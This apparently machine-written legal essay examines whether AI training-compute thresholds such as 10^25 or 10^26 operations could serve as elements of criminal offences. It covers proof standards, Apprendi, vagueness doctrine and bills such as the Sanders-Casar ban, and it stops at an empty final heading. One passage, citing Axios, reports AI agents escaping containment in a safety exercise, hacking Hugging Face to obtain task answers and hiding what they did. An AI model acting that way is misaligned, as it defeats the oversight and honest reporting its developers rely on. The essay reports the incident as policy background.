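# Training-compute thresholds as elements of a criminal offence

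## Thresholds, offence elements and the criminal standard of proof

A compute threshold is a number of computer operations used in training, such as 10^26, above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. Lawmakers treat the number of operations as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, the model may be. So far they have mostly used thresholds to impose administrative duties on developers, such as notifying an authority, testing the model or reporting serious incidents. A legislature could also write a threshold into a criminal offence, for instance by making it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the training exceeded that number.

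Lawyers and AI researchers have written little about prosecutions involving training-compute thresholds. Much of the argument therefore relies on analogies with offences that already depend on a quantity, such as the weight of a drug or the value of stolen goods. The main examples are American, with other legal systems included where their rules differ.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, because most AI training uses floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form like scientific notation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also count integer operations, since developers may not always rely on floating-point arithmetic. Training compute is easy to confuse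 with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, and 10^26 would take 530,000 chips for a week, or a single chip for some 10,000 years. Real training runs need more chip time because they never keep every chip at top speed.

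Estimates for actual models help to place the two figures. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The first model it put above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By late 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was putting the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

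Lawmakers care about the total because of scaling laws. When developers train larger models on more data, and so spend more compute, the models' prediction errors fall fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped only at around 2 × 10^22 operations. A compute threshold also has administrative advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. A cloud company that rents out the chips can help check it without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

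Training compute is only a proxy for risk, since some models above a threshold are harmless and some below it are dangerous. A fixed number of operations also buys a more capable model each year, because algorithms improve. The same article cites research finding that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using the threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and say that it should not determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt. They were writing about regulation, where the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter has to do some paperwork and testing. The stakes are higher if crossing the same threshold can send someone to prison.

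### The same figure as a regulatory trigger and as an offence element

A regulatory trigger is a fact that places a developer under duties such as reporting, without itself making anyone guilty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26 training operations as a trigger. Companies developing models above that figure had to notify the government and share safety test results. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar duties enacted by California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

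An offence element is a fact that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt before a court can convict.

Suppose a company finishes a model and its engineers estimate the training compute at 1.05 × 10^26 operations, 5 per cent above a threshold of 10^26. Under a reporting law, the company files a report. If the engineers have overcounted and the true total is 0.99 × 10^26, the company has filed a report it did not need to file, which does little harm. If they are unsure, they can report anyway, and the regulator can ask for the records and correct the figure later, so nobody needs to determine the total to within a few per cent.

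Now suppose that training a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence is a crime carrying up to five years in prison, and that the company had no licence. The same overcount now means that there was no crime. The defence will hire its own experts to recount the operations, and it only has to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt that the total exceeded the threshold.

A reporting threshold can become an element of an offence even if the number and the way developers count compute stay the same. If the legislature makes it a crime to withhold a required report, a prosecutor has to show that the company owed the report, which it did only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. In any statute, the threshold is an element if a court could not convict a defendant whose total turned out to be below it, even if the rest of the statute is about paperwork.

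### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof wins by showing that its account is more likely true than not. British lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require much more. In the United States, the constitutional authority for this is the Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970).

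The case concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of taking $112 from a woman's pocketbook. New York law let a family court judge decide such cases on a preponderance of the evidence. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the evidence did not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but found against him under the lower standard, and the boy faced up to six years' confinement in a training school. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime" charged, for children as well as adults. Justice Black dissented because the Constitution nowhere mentions the standard, but the majority's rule has stood. The opinion cites a treatise on evidence for the point that common-law jurisdictions generally accept the reasonable-doubt standard.

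Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, explained why civil and criminal cases have different standards of proof. A court can only form a belief about what probably happened, and some of its beliefs will be wrong. The standard of proof affects which errors are more common. In a civil suit over money, a mistaken judgment for either side is about equally bad, so a claim need only be more likely true than not. In a criminal case, Harlan wrote, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free, so the standard is higher, which leads to fewer wrongful convictions but more wrongful acquittals.

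Compute thresholds make the gap between the civil and criminal standards unusually easy to see, because measurement error can be quantified. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate of 1.05 × 10^26 for the company above has a standard error of 5 per cent. If errors are normally distributed and there is no other evidence, the chance that the true total exceeds 10^26 is about 83 per cent. A regulator suing for a civil fine would win on that evidence. In a criminal trial, the remaining chance of roughly one in six that the company stayed within the limit would be hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the estimate were 1.5 × 10^26 with the same proportional error, almost no doubt would remain. Courts do not attach a percentage to reasonable doubt, and Harlan called both standards quantitatively imprecise, so the arithmetic is only a guide to where the hard cases lie (just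 above the limit).

Because the rule covers every necessary fact, strong evidence on one element cannot make up for weak evidence on another. If the offence requires more than 10^26 operations, prosecutors must prove that the training run exceeded that number, even if they convincingly show that the company hid the run and that the model was dangerous.

### Sentencing facts, definitions and defences

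A legislature that foresees this difficulty may try to keep the compute figure from the jury by leaving it out of the definition of the offence and letting a judge consider it at sentencing, on a lower standard of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) largely prevents this, because any fact that raises a sentence above the statutory maximum, other than a prior conviction, must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

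Charles Apprendi fired several shots into the home of an African-American family and pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm for an unlawful purpose, which carried five to ten years. A separate hate crime statute raised the range to between ten and twenty years if the judge found, on a preponderance of the evidence, that the defendant had acted to intimidate people because of their race. The judge found that Apprendi had done so and sentenced him to twelve years. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was unconstitutional. Prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the penalty above the statutory maximum. New Jersey argued that racial motive was a "sentencing factor" rather than an element of the crime. The majority answered that the inquiry is one "not of form, but of effect", and depends on whether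 the finding exposes the defendant to more punishment than the jury's verdict allows.

Thirteen years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to minimum sentences in *Alleyne v. United States* (2013). A jury found that Allen Alleyne had used or carried a gun in a robbery, an offence with a five-year minimum. The judge then found that someone had brandished the gun, which raised the minimum to seven years. The maximum was life either way, so the judge could have imposed seven years without that finding. The Court still treated brandishing as an element of the offence because it raised the minimum sentence.

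One precedent cited in *Alleyne* involves a threshold similar to one for compute. In *Hope v. Commonwealth*, a Massachusetts larceny case of 1845, the punishment depended on whether the stolen property was worth more than $100. The state court held that the prosecution had to state the value in the indictment, the formal charge. Likewise, if unlicensed training carries up to five years in prison, and up to ten where the total exceeds 10^26 operations, the total is an element of the ten-year offence. It is also an element if exceeding the threshold triggers a two-year minimum sentence. No court has yet applied these cases to training compute, but their reasoning does not depend on the kind of quantity being measured.

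Moving the number into a definitions clause does even less to change its status as an element of the offence. A statute might prohibit training a "covered model" without a licence and define that term elsewhere as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A jury cannot find that the defendant trained a covered model without finding that the total exceeded 10^26, so the number is still a fact necessary to constitute the crime. *Apprendi* concerned sentencing provisions, but the majority's reasoning that a fact's place in the criminal code does not determine whether it is an element applies at least as strongly to definitions.

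A legislature could try to avoid the rule by making a low compute total a defence that the developer would have to prove. The Court has allowed states to put the burden of proving some defences on defendants, but has warned that the Constitution limits their power to redefine elements of an offence as defences. A statute that presumed every model to be above 10^26 operations until its developer proved otherwise would invite a constitutional challenge on that ground.

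The other way is to set a single wide range of punishment. Judges may still find facts themselves when choosing a sentence within the range the verdict authorises. If all unlicensed training carried up to ten years, a judge could give a longer sentence for 5 × 10^26 operations than for 10^24 without asking the jury about either figure. But the offence would then cover every unlicensed model, including a student's, and expose its maker to the ten-year maximum. The *Apprendi* majority thought legislators would hesitate to pass laws so broad, and added that it would question whether a code rewritten to escape the rule was constitutional.

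### Measurement, proof and knowledge

Disputes over a compute threshold can concern what the figure measures, how prosecutors prove it, or what the defendant knew about it. A case may be strong on one of these and fail on another.

Suppose the company's 1.05 × 10^26 operations consist of 0.98 × 10^26 in the main training run and 0.07 × 10^26 in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after that run. Both sides may accept these numbers but disagree about whether the company crossed the threshold, because that depends on whether the statute counts fine-tuning. The legislature has to supply a counting rule, since there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and better evidence cannot settle what the rule should be. Once the rule is fixed, the total may still be hard to prove because the company has lost its logs or the experts disagree about how heavily the chips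 were used. Even if the total is undisputed, the executives on trial may have relied on an internal estimate of 0.97 × 10^26.

Whether that mistake excuses them depends on the mental element (*mens rea*), which is what the defendant must have known, intended or disregarded to commit the offence. A compute offence could require that the developer knew the total exceeded 10^26, or only that it ignored an obvious risk of exceeding it.

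Under strict liability, prosecutors don't have to prove a mental element, either for the whole offence or for one element of it. A legislature could require proof that the executives knew they had no licence, but impose strict liability for the number of operations, so that an honest miscount would be no excuse. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the total was above 10^26.

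## The case for making a compute figure part of the crime

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt work on AI systems above a compute threshold and send some violators to prison. The bill appears to do what the previous section described as a hypothetical.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

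The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which broadly means AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. It would also pause work on less capable but still advanced systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

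*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, sets a maximum sentence of 20 years, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties extend to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, and companies face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The required mental element is fairly low. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so a developer who suspected that a run would pass the threshold and carried on could be guilty.

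If a court can imprison someone for breaking the pause, the threshold of 10^25 operations is an element of that crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that, while the pause was in force, the defendant worked on a system whose training compute reached the threshold. This would be easy to prove against the largest laboratories. Estimates by Epoch AI and David Sacks put GPT-4 at about twice the threshold and the leading models of late 2026 at about a hundred times the threshold, so no such laboratory could plausibly argue that its total was only 9 × 10^24. Close cases would involve smaller developers, or older and cheaper kinds of model.

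Congress is unlikely to pass the bill in its present form. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) says it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Senate version, S. 5493, will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since spoken of a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the September bill, but other people who worry about superintelligence have not. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gives the sponsors credit but prefers "a more measured approach".

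### Fair notice and the vagueness doctrine

Sanders argues for the bill mainly because he thinks AI is dangerous. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, and told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. This is an argument for a pause, but it doesn't explain why the amount of computation used in training should decide which work has to stop. Supporters of a threshold can appeal to the old criminal law principle that a statute must tell people in advance what it forbids.

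American courts enforce the principle through the vagueness doctrine. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Later decisions, including *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), put more weight on the danger that a vague law lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom to pursue. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly requires that people be able to foresee which acts will make them criminally liable.

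A number in a criminal statute can let people know beforehand what is forbidden. In 1919 Congress made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and prosecutors used the law against a St. Louis grocery company over the price of its sugar. The Supreme Court struck the provision down in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) because it set no ascertainable standard of guilt. One jury might think a price fair and another might think it outrageous, and the grocer could not know beforehand which view his jury would take. If Congress had set a maximum price per pound, the grocer could have known what he was allowed to charge.

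"Superintelligence" has some of the same problems as "unreasonable". Stan describes the bill's definition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The outline of 3 September had set a lower bar, covering any system that matched human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A model that equalled people at a third of all office work might meet the earlier definition but fall well short of the later one. Under either version, a developer would have to guess whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert, and how to divide mental work into countable domains.

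The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's examples include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. According to Reason, the first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

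It is already hard to say what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason treats it as debatable whether a doubling qualifies. It also notes that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to automate research. If that description is right, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law on the day it took effect, and prosecutors would have to choose which of them to charge.

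If the offence uses a compute figure, two people who agree on how many operations a training run used, and on which operations count, can't disagree about whether the total exceeds 10^25. A legislature can settle which operations count by putting a counting rule in the statute, which is much easier than writing a rule for counting the domains of human thought.

However, a court would not necessarily strike down a ban on superintelligence. Criminal law often makes guilt depend on matters of degree. The Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade in *Nash v. United States* (1913), where Justice Holmes remarked that a person's fate often depends on judging such matters as a jury later will. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court held that a law is vague if it leaves unclear what fact must be proved, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove.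 Prosecutors might find it very hard to prove that a model could disempower humanity, but jurors would have some idea of what they were being asked to decide.

The precursor clause is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down as unconstitutionally vague a sentencing provision that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges applying it had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how risky that was. The majority said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws under which juries assess the risk of what a defendant actually did. This favours the precursor clause, because a prosecution under it would concern a real model. But deciding whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence still requires predicting how the technology will develop, and researchers disagree about that.

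Tighter drafting would give developers more certainty. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley of Missouri in 2025, also defines superintelligence by listing characteristics. Under the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a system must show all of them, or be easy to modify so that it does. This definition is clearer than one that a system can meet with any single item, although each item still needs interpreting.

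A numerical limit can be fair even if people can't sense exactly when they cross it. When California made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.10 per cent or more, drivers objected that nobody can feel the difference between 0.09 and 0.10. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), because the statute was exact and anyone who had drunk enough to come near the limit had reason to know that driving was risky. An AI developer can tell more easily than a driver how close it is to the limit, because its engineers can estimate a training run's total compute when they plan it and track the figure as the run proceeds.

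### Acting before any harm occurs

A developer can cross a compute threshold before the model has done anything, which supporters count as an advantage. If the crime depended on what a model can do, the authorities would have to wait until the model existed and then test it, and testing can go wrong. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts an incident, cited by Sanders when he announced the bill, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a task, and tried to hide what they were doing.

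The difference is largest for attempts. Suppose investigators find a company halfway through a training run. Its planning documents set a target of 5 × 10^25 operations, and it has reserved enough chips to reach that. Under a law with a threshold of 10^25, a prosecutor could charge an attempt based on the plan and the chip contracts. An attempt to build superintelligence would be far harder to prove. The prosecutor would usually have to show that the company intended the forbidden result, and the company could answer that it hoped for a better coding assistant and did not know whether the model would outperform humans at most tasks. That might well be true, since abilities can appear unpredictably as training compute grows.

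A compute threshold would also change what jurors have to decide. Without one, a jury might have to determine whether a particular model was dangerous, after hearing experts who disagree about AI risk in general. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, calls an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, while other specialists think such fears are badly exaggerated. Two juries might reach different verdicts on nearly identical models. If the element is a number of operations, Congress debates the danger once, when it chooses the threshold. The jury then decides a question about a past event, much as it does when it determines how much money someone stole.

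With a compute figure in the offence, jurors don't have to decide whether a model was dangerous. This is probably the most practical argument for including one, but the drawback is that jurors would have to ignore the law to acquit someone because the model was harmless.

### Other proposals

Most other proposals to restrain advanced AI lack either a compute threshold or criminal penalties, or leave one of them for someone else to supply. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, S. 2938 defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, unless Congress approves a different definition from the Secretary of Energy. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that the main sanction is a fine on the developer of at least $1 million a day, which could bankrupt a small company but would not send an engineer to prison.

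In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training through compute thresholds and check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. The draft handles dangerous research separately, through legal prohibitions. This division suggests that a numerical limit suits training better than research, because inspectors can estimate how much training a data centre has done but have no comparable quantity to measure for an algorithmic idea. The treaty would bind governments, so whether an individual developer went to prison would depend on the criminal laws each country passed to implement it.

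The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, included criminal liability in a model bill in 2024. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a commentary on the proposal, lists permits, hardware monitoring, risk classes for AI systems, and civil and criminal liability for non-compliance or misuse. If the need for a permit depends on risk class, and risk class depends on compute, the compute figure would again be an element of the offence of training without a permit. Later that year a group of senators proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, officially titled *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*. It would have set up that office as a specialist regulator inside the Department of Commerce. The bill went to committee and lapsed with that Congress.

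In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes its aim as preventing the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" in the UK and beyond. A British court applying a ban in those words would face the same questions about domains and benchmarks as an American one, unless the law also set a compute figure. These questions may never reach a British court, because Parliament very rarely passes private members' bills like this one.

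### Two American precedents

The United States has already had two legal duties under which a figure of 10^26 operations could have mattered to a criminal conviction, though neither made training the model a crime.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Anyone who wilfully fails to provide information required under the act faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the company was developing or intended to develop a model above the threshold, and so owed a report, and that the defendant wilfully withheld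 it. No prosecution appears to have followed before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. There was little to prosecute, because the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10^26 operations came out the following month.

The other was an export control, ECCN 4E091, which the Commerce Department created in January 2025 to cover the weights of certain AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The control excluded models whose weights the developer had published. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully exports a controlled item without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the weights were unpublished, that they came from a model above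 the threshold, that the defendant sent them somewhere that required a licence, and that the defendant acted wilfully. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so no prosecution ever tested the figure.

These precedents show that officials were willing to attach serious penalties to a compute figure, but they give less support to an offence of training above a threshold. Courts generally read "wilfully" in such statutes to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which protects someone who makes an honest mistake about the total. A company unsure of its total could also have filed the report or applied for the licence anyway. That option would not exist during the Sanders-Casar pause, because the department that grants charters would still be setting itself up. A cautious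 developer would have to stay well below the threshold.

### Alcohol limits and drug weights

Nobody has yet faced trial over a compute threshold, so supporters have to argue from other crimes that depend on a number. The closest is driving above the per se ("in itself") alcohol limit, which is a crime whether or not the driver was swerving. Errors in breath tests complicate the proof, but the offence itself is simple. Drinking and driving are each legal, but driving after drinking becomes a crime above a set alcohol level. Training an AI model would likewise be legal up to the compute threshold and criminal above it.

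Drug weights are a weaker analogy. Selling cocaine is a crime at any weight, and a larger amount mostly raises the sentence. Whatever the law requires a dealer to know about the weight, a dealer who misjudges it has still knowingly done something illegal. With a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer that uses 0.99 × 10^25 has committed no offence.

Alcohol limits also rest on measurements of harm. In the 1960s the researcher Robert Borkenstein and his colleagues compared the blood alcohol levels of thousands of drivers who had crashed in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with those of drivers who passed the same places without crashing. The risk of a crash rose steeply at higher levels. Legislatures therefore knew roughly how dangerous each level was, but they still had to choose a limit, and they chose different ones. Most American states use 0.08 per cent, while Utah uses 0.05.

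No such curve links training compute to harm. Total compute roughly indicates a model's abilities, but whether those abilities lead to harm depends on what the developer trained the model to do, what safeguards it has and who uses it. Researchers don't have thousands of AI catastrophes to compare with thousands of uneventful releases. The relationship between compute and harm also changes as algorithms improve, whereas a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent impairs a driver about as much today as it did in 1964.

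American drug law shows that a number legislators choose without good evidence can survive in court for decades. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack cocaine, but required 500 grams of powder cocaine for the same minimum. The US Sentencing Commission later reported several times that this 100-to-1 ratio greatly overstated the difference in harm. Federal appeals courts kept upholding it anyway, and people were sentenced under it until Congress reduced it to about 18 to 1 in 2010.

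Supporters can reply that a precautionary offence doesn't need the equivalent of crash statistics for drunk driving. Sanders has compared the possible harm from AI to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. If that is the danger, a legislature would act too late if it waited for enough catastrophes to measure how risk rises with compute. It needs only a reasonable proxy, which is a fact that officials can check and that tracks the danger closely enough. Some people will then commit the crime with models that would never have hurt anyone, just as some drunk drivers would have reached home safely.

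In *Jacob Ruppert, Inc. v. Caffey* (1920), a case from the start of Prohibition, the US Supreme Court let Congress set an alcohol limit knowing that it would catch some harmless beer. Congress had banned intoxicating beer, then defined it as beer with at least half of one per cent alcohol. Jacob Ruppert, a New York brewer, complained that his beer was above that figure but too weak to make anyone drunk. The Court upheld the definition, noting that many states had adopted similar limits because a ban was very hard to enforce if each case required proof that the drink was intoxicating. If an American court took the same approach to training compute, it would probably accept 10^25 operations as a rational threshold, even without proof that models above it are dangerous.

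Whether the figure justifies a long prison sentence is a harder question. In California, a first drink-driving offence in which nobody is hurt carries at most six months in jail, and decades of evidence support the blood-alcohol limit. The Sanders-Casar bill would allow up to 20 years in prison for an offence based on a figure with much less evidence behind it. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons fits the harm they fear better than it fits the evidence, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a model that could overthrow a government, whereas physicists know how much plutonium a bomb needs.

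The argument from precaution is stronger for a short pause than for a permanent offence. A rough proxy may be good enough for a year or two while a regulator hires staff and develops better tests, and improvements in algorithms have less time to make the threshold obsolete. The Sanders-Casar pause is temporary, but it would end when the new department was ready, and the reported terms set no date for that.

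## The case for keeping the figure out of the crime

Some opponents of a compute offence would keep the threshold as a regulatory trigger but reserve prison for other conduct, such as defying an official order or lying to a regulator. Others think training compute is too weakly related to danger for any serious legal use, including as a regulatory trigger.

### Punishing disobedience

The most developed example of the trigger approach is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't make training one a crime, but if the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can order its developer to suspend or restrict the model's development,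 release or internal use. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing at the department, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days and can renew it after making a new finding. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

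This procedure would greatly help a company whose engineers estimate their total at 1.05 × 10^26 operations, give or take 5 per cent. If unlicensed training were an offence, they might already be criminals without being sure of it. Under section 8, they risk prison only after receiving a document that names their company and model and describes what they must stop doing. They can obey it without settling the exact total. Outsiders who help the developer, such as cloud companies, have similar protection, because an order binds them only if they have "actual notice" of it. The criminal clause doesn't repeat that phrase for the developer, but it would be hard to violate an order wilfully without knowing about it.

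Section 8 also fits Heim and Koessler's view that compute should prompt scrutiny but should not by itself determine what a developer must do about the risk. They accept precautionary restrictions based on compute, provided that regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary. The Secretary must rescind an emergency order once the danger has passed, but a prison sentence is much harder to reverse.

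The main weakness is that the Secretary can only suspend a model the Secretary knows about, so a developer that trains in secret will never receive an order to defy. The bill relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million a day to make developers publish and report what they are doing. A year of the maximum penalty would total $365 million, which a company that had spent several billion dollars on a model could pay. Supporters of a direct compute offence can fairly argue that the threat of prison is most useful against hidden training, which section 8 doesn't reach.

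### Whether the order settles the number

Suppose the company ignores a final order and argues at trial that its true total was 0.98 × 10^26 operations. If that is right, the model was never a frontier model and the Secretary had no power to suspend it. The prosecution would reply that the total no longer matters. The criminal clause punishes violation of "an emergency order", which the bill defines by the procedure used to issue it, without mentioning compute. Another clause bars re-examining the validity of a final order in an action under the enforcement subsection. "Action" often means a civil suit, but that subsection also contains the criminal penalty.

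The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed this kind of restriction before. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a beef dealer was prosecuted for selling meat above a wartime price ceiling. Congress had required all challenges to the ceilings to go to a special court, and the dealer had not brought one there. The Supreme Court held that he could not attack the ceiling at his criminal trial because he had had an adequate opportunity to do so in the special court. English law similarly restricts challenges to some official notices. In *R v Wicks* (1998), the House of Lords held that a man prosecuted for ignoring a planning enforcement notice could not contest its validity at his trial.

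The company's best answer is *Estep v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court let two men who had refused military induction argue that their draft boards had exceeded their powers, although the statute made the boards' decisions "final". A Secretary who suspended a model below the threshold would arguably have exceeded the power Congress gave. Even so, the jury might not get to decide whether the model was above the threshold. In *Cox v. United States* (1947), another draft case, the Court had the trial judge, not the jury, decide whether the board's decision had some basis in the file. A judge who applied that approach to compute would look only for some evidence that training took more than 10^26 operations, which is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

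A final order would probably settle the figure, or leave only a narrow question for the judge. It is less certain that a provisional order would. Except for certain constitutional claims, the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order follows. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days and no final order replaced it, prosecutors could charge someone with violating it even though no court had checked the Secretary's figure. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about people who returned to the country after deportation, the Supreme Court held that due process requires some meaningful review of an administrative order before it can help to convict someone. A court applying that decision might well let the company contest the figure.

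An order could also introduce a different compute figure that prosecutors would have to prove. The Secretary may define a restriction by "specified facts or circumstances", and so could let a company continue its research on models below 10^25 operations. The company would then break the order only if it exceeded that figure. But an order normally also covers fine-tuned versions of the named model and later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, however little compute they use. A trial over one of these models would depend on how much it had learned from the named model.

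### Punishing lies

Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. Suppose a company's logs show 3 × 10^26 operations and an executive tells the Commerce Department that the total was 9 × 10^25. Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive's figure was false, that the executive knew it, and that it was capable of influencing the department. They wouldn't have to prove the exact total. The threshold would mainly explain why the lie mattered. If the executive had reported 0.98 × 10^26 and the logs showed 1.02 × 10^26, a jury might reasonably treat the difference as a rounding error.

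Even criminal liability for false certification has met resistance. Early versions of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, would have required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, removed the perjury provision after the industry objected, leaving only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill.

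### The civil pattern

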